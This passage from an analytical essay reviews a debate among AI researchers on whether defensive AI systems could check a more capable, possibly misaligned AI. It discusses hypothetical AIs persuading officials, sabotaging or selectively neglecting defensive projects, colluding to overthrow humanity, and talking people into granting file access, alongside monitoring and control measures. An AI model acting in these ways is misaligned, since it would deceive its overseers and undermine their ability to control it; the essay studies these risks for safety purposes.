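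The warden results give this idea limited support, since a slightly weaker AI provided most of the protection that an equal one did. Buterin says defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else roughly keeps up. He therefore accepts the cautious version of the claim, and disagrees with the scenario mainly about whether such a large gap is inevitable.

He also argues that a defence needn't be reliable to be useful, because a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already has a strong position to lose. If an AI needs to win over ten officials one after another, and each attempt carries a 20% risk of exposure, it has only an 11% chance of finishing undetected. A mass scammer can fail thousands of times and carry on, but an AI that a company can switch off might be shut down after one failure. This advantage depends on people acting on the warning,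 and they may not if they already trust the AI.

### Whether six months is too far behind

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could prepare countermeasures to any particular plan. But he thought that "a six-month lead is probably too big of a lead" when AI is improving very quickly, because the stronger AI might find a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making it trustworthy to take more than three months.

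How much a lag matters depends on how fast AI improves. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Buterin explained that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios between their abilities stay the same. If abilities double every year, an AI six months ahead of another is always about 1.4 times as capable. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio grows.

Suppose that ability is inversely proportional to the time left before some future date. The leader is 1.25 times as capable as a rival six months behind when the date is two years away, twice as capable when it is six months away, and seven times as capable when it is one month away. Buterin said the worst case is a sudden leap that lets whoever makes it first find all the other improvements before anyone else.

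The best open-weight model currently lags by about three months, which is close to the gap that would make Kokotajlo more optimistic. But he was worried about private models during a period when AI was speeding up AI research. If research ran at ten times its usual pace, six months would bring five years of progress. Nobody has tested a warden that far behind its attacker, so no existing result can confirm or refute his fear.

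Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, disagreed in a comment on the post. He thought a six-month delay would be fine, because a takeover and the rollout of physical infrastructure would both take years. It might then be enough for one company to build a trustworthy AI, even if others failed. Davidson considered this a reason not to merge all the companies into a single project.

His argument works better for factories and weapons than for persuasion, since an AI can talk to an official without building anything. But if the AI were persuading the official to approve something physical, such as a robot army, the army would still have to be built. That would give defenders time to notice what was happening and reverse the decision, provided the people who made it were still willing to listen.

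### Why nobody built the defence beforehand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, raised a more practical objection to the view that defensive AI will stay ahead because AI improves gradually. He said he had not yet read Buterin's essay. He asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of "AI-induced psychosis", the delusions some people develop during long conversations with chatbots, and why nobody had built one in advance if defences naturally keep up.

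This objection doesn't depend on superintelligence, so we can compare it with what has happened so far. Much of the record supports Yudkowsky. The eurozone was late to introduce payee checks, and Meta disbanded a successful anti-scam team. Researchers have shown in an experiment that an AI can argue people out of conspiracy theories, but that doesn't ensure that such a tool will reach the people who need it.

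British banks are a counterexample. They can see the losses from fraud and often have to pay for them, and they stopped a growing share of attempted unauthorised fraud from 2022 to 2025. No company has a comparable incentive to protect a lonely person from a delusion or a voter from a manipulative argument. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest for harms that nobody is required to pay for.

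It also weakens Buterin's claim that better technology would spread quickly. A more capable AI can shorten research and manufacturing, but in the earlier example of a bank responding to a new scam, most of the delay came from noticing the scam, investigating it and approving a response. An AI with authority over those steps could speed them up, but the defender would then depend heavily on its loyalty.

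### Whose side the defending AIs would take

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, thought Buterin had overlooked who would make the defences. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so people would have to ask the attacker to protect them, and it could fail to produce the crucial technology or produce a poor version. Demski thought even hundreds of AI companies might not solve the problem, because they would all train their models on similar data with similar methods.

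Davidson replied that sabotage might expose the AI. A company could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own list, and treat a glaring omission as a warning. The company could also train the AI not to hold back. He conceded that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble.

Kokotajlo doubted that it would look damning if an AI worked conspicuously on many defensive projects but neglected the few that would stop it. Worried employees might never persuade their colleagues that anything was wrong. By analogy, outside experts could list the ten best ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and the company might be pursuing none of them, but most people would conclude that it had different priorities.

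Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, suggested that if there were several superintelligent AIs and all were misaligned, they might collude to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't expose the others for a reward, since people can offer contracts that courts enforce. Finnveden supported making such offers but thought people probably wouldn't offer enough, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. He added that people also couldn't judge which AI was telling the truth once the AIs passed some level of ability.

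Simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues provide a little evidence on whether similar AIs can work against each other. The strong warden was the same model as the attacker it watched, yet it still gave the best protection on average, so shared training doesn't automatically make two copies cooperate. But the simulations barely test Finnveden's concern, because the researchers assigned each copy its role and neither had a goal of its own that would have made collusion worthwhile.

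Even loyal AIs may fail together if they resemble one another. Suppose three defending AIs each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one attack in 1,000. But if half of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss about one in 20. Adding another company's model helps much less when both models learned from the same material.

Disloyalty is harder to measure than shared mistakes, because an AI could give honest advice on thousands of small decisions and deceive its user on the one that mattered. A good record in everyday use would therefore be weak evidence of loyalty. If the defending AI is already on the attacker's side, the attacker does not need a large lead in capability, but a large lead would make the problem worse because people would find it harder to check the AI's advice.

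### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate pays too much attention to intelligence. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that intelligence has no clear meaning as a single scale for ranking people, animals and machines. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools.

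"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but that people can prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Its proposed methods include giving each system only the access it needs, auditing its work and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Simpler, more reliable AI systems could also oversee more capable ones. The paper also argues that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

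*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on Substack, objects that this last point is true only by definition. If AI is always compared with people who have AI, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. It cites chess, where teams of people and computers once beat computers alone, but by about 2013 the human partner added nothing. It also argues that intelligence has historically gone with power, because powerful people hire the scientists they need, and that an AI could hire people too.

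The chess example suggests that human help can become worthless, but chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board. A bank can change the rules during the contest, for example by requiring a call-back, and can use records the attacker has never seen. These advantages may last after human judgement stops being useful, though we can't infer from chess how much they would help against a far more capable opponent.

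Narayanan and Kapoor also make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, because human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible. They criticise persuasion tests in which participants had nothing to lose, or at most gave a £20 bonus to charity.

According to the reply, the prediction is already close to failing. The reply cites an experiment in which GPT-4 with personal information was usually more persuasive than people in debates, as well as suicides linked to chatbots. The experiment doesn't test the prediction, because people lose nothing when their opponent wins a debate. The deaths are much closer to the kind of harm at issue, but they can't show whether a trained human manipulator would have had less influence.

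The week-long test of AI friendship and the warden study don't settle the question either, because neither compared AI with skilled human persuaders when people had something substantial to lose. Such a test would be very hard to run ethically.

Even if the prediction is right, AI could still do enormous harm. Human scammers already take people's life savings, and an AI that merely matched their skill could talk to many more people. Narayanan and Kapoor mention limited patience as a minor human weakness that complicates their prediction, but it matters a lot in a romance scam, which may need months of daily messages.

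Persuasion also makes it harder to separate intelligence from power. People decide what an AI system may access, so a system with little power could try to talk them into giving it more, as the attacker did in the warden study's file-access scenario. Software that requires a second approval would limit how much such a system could gain by persuading one person.
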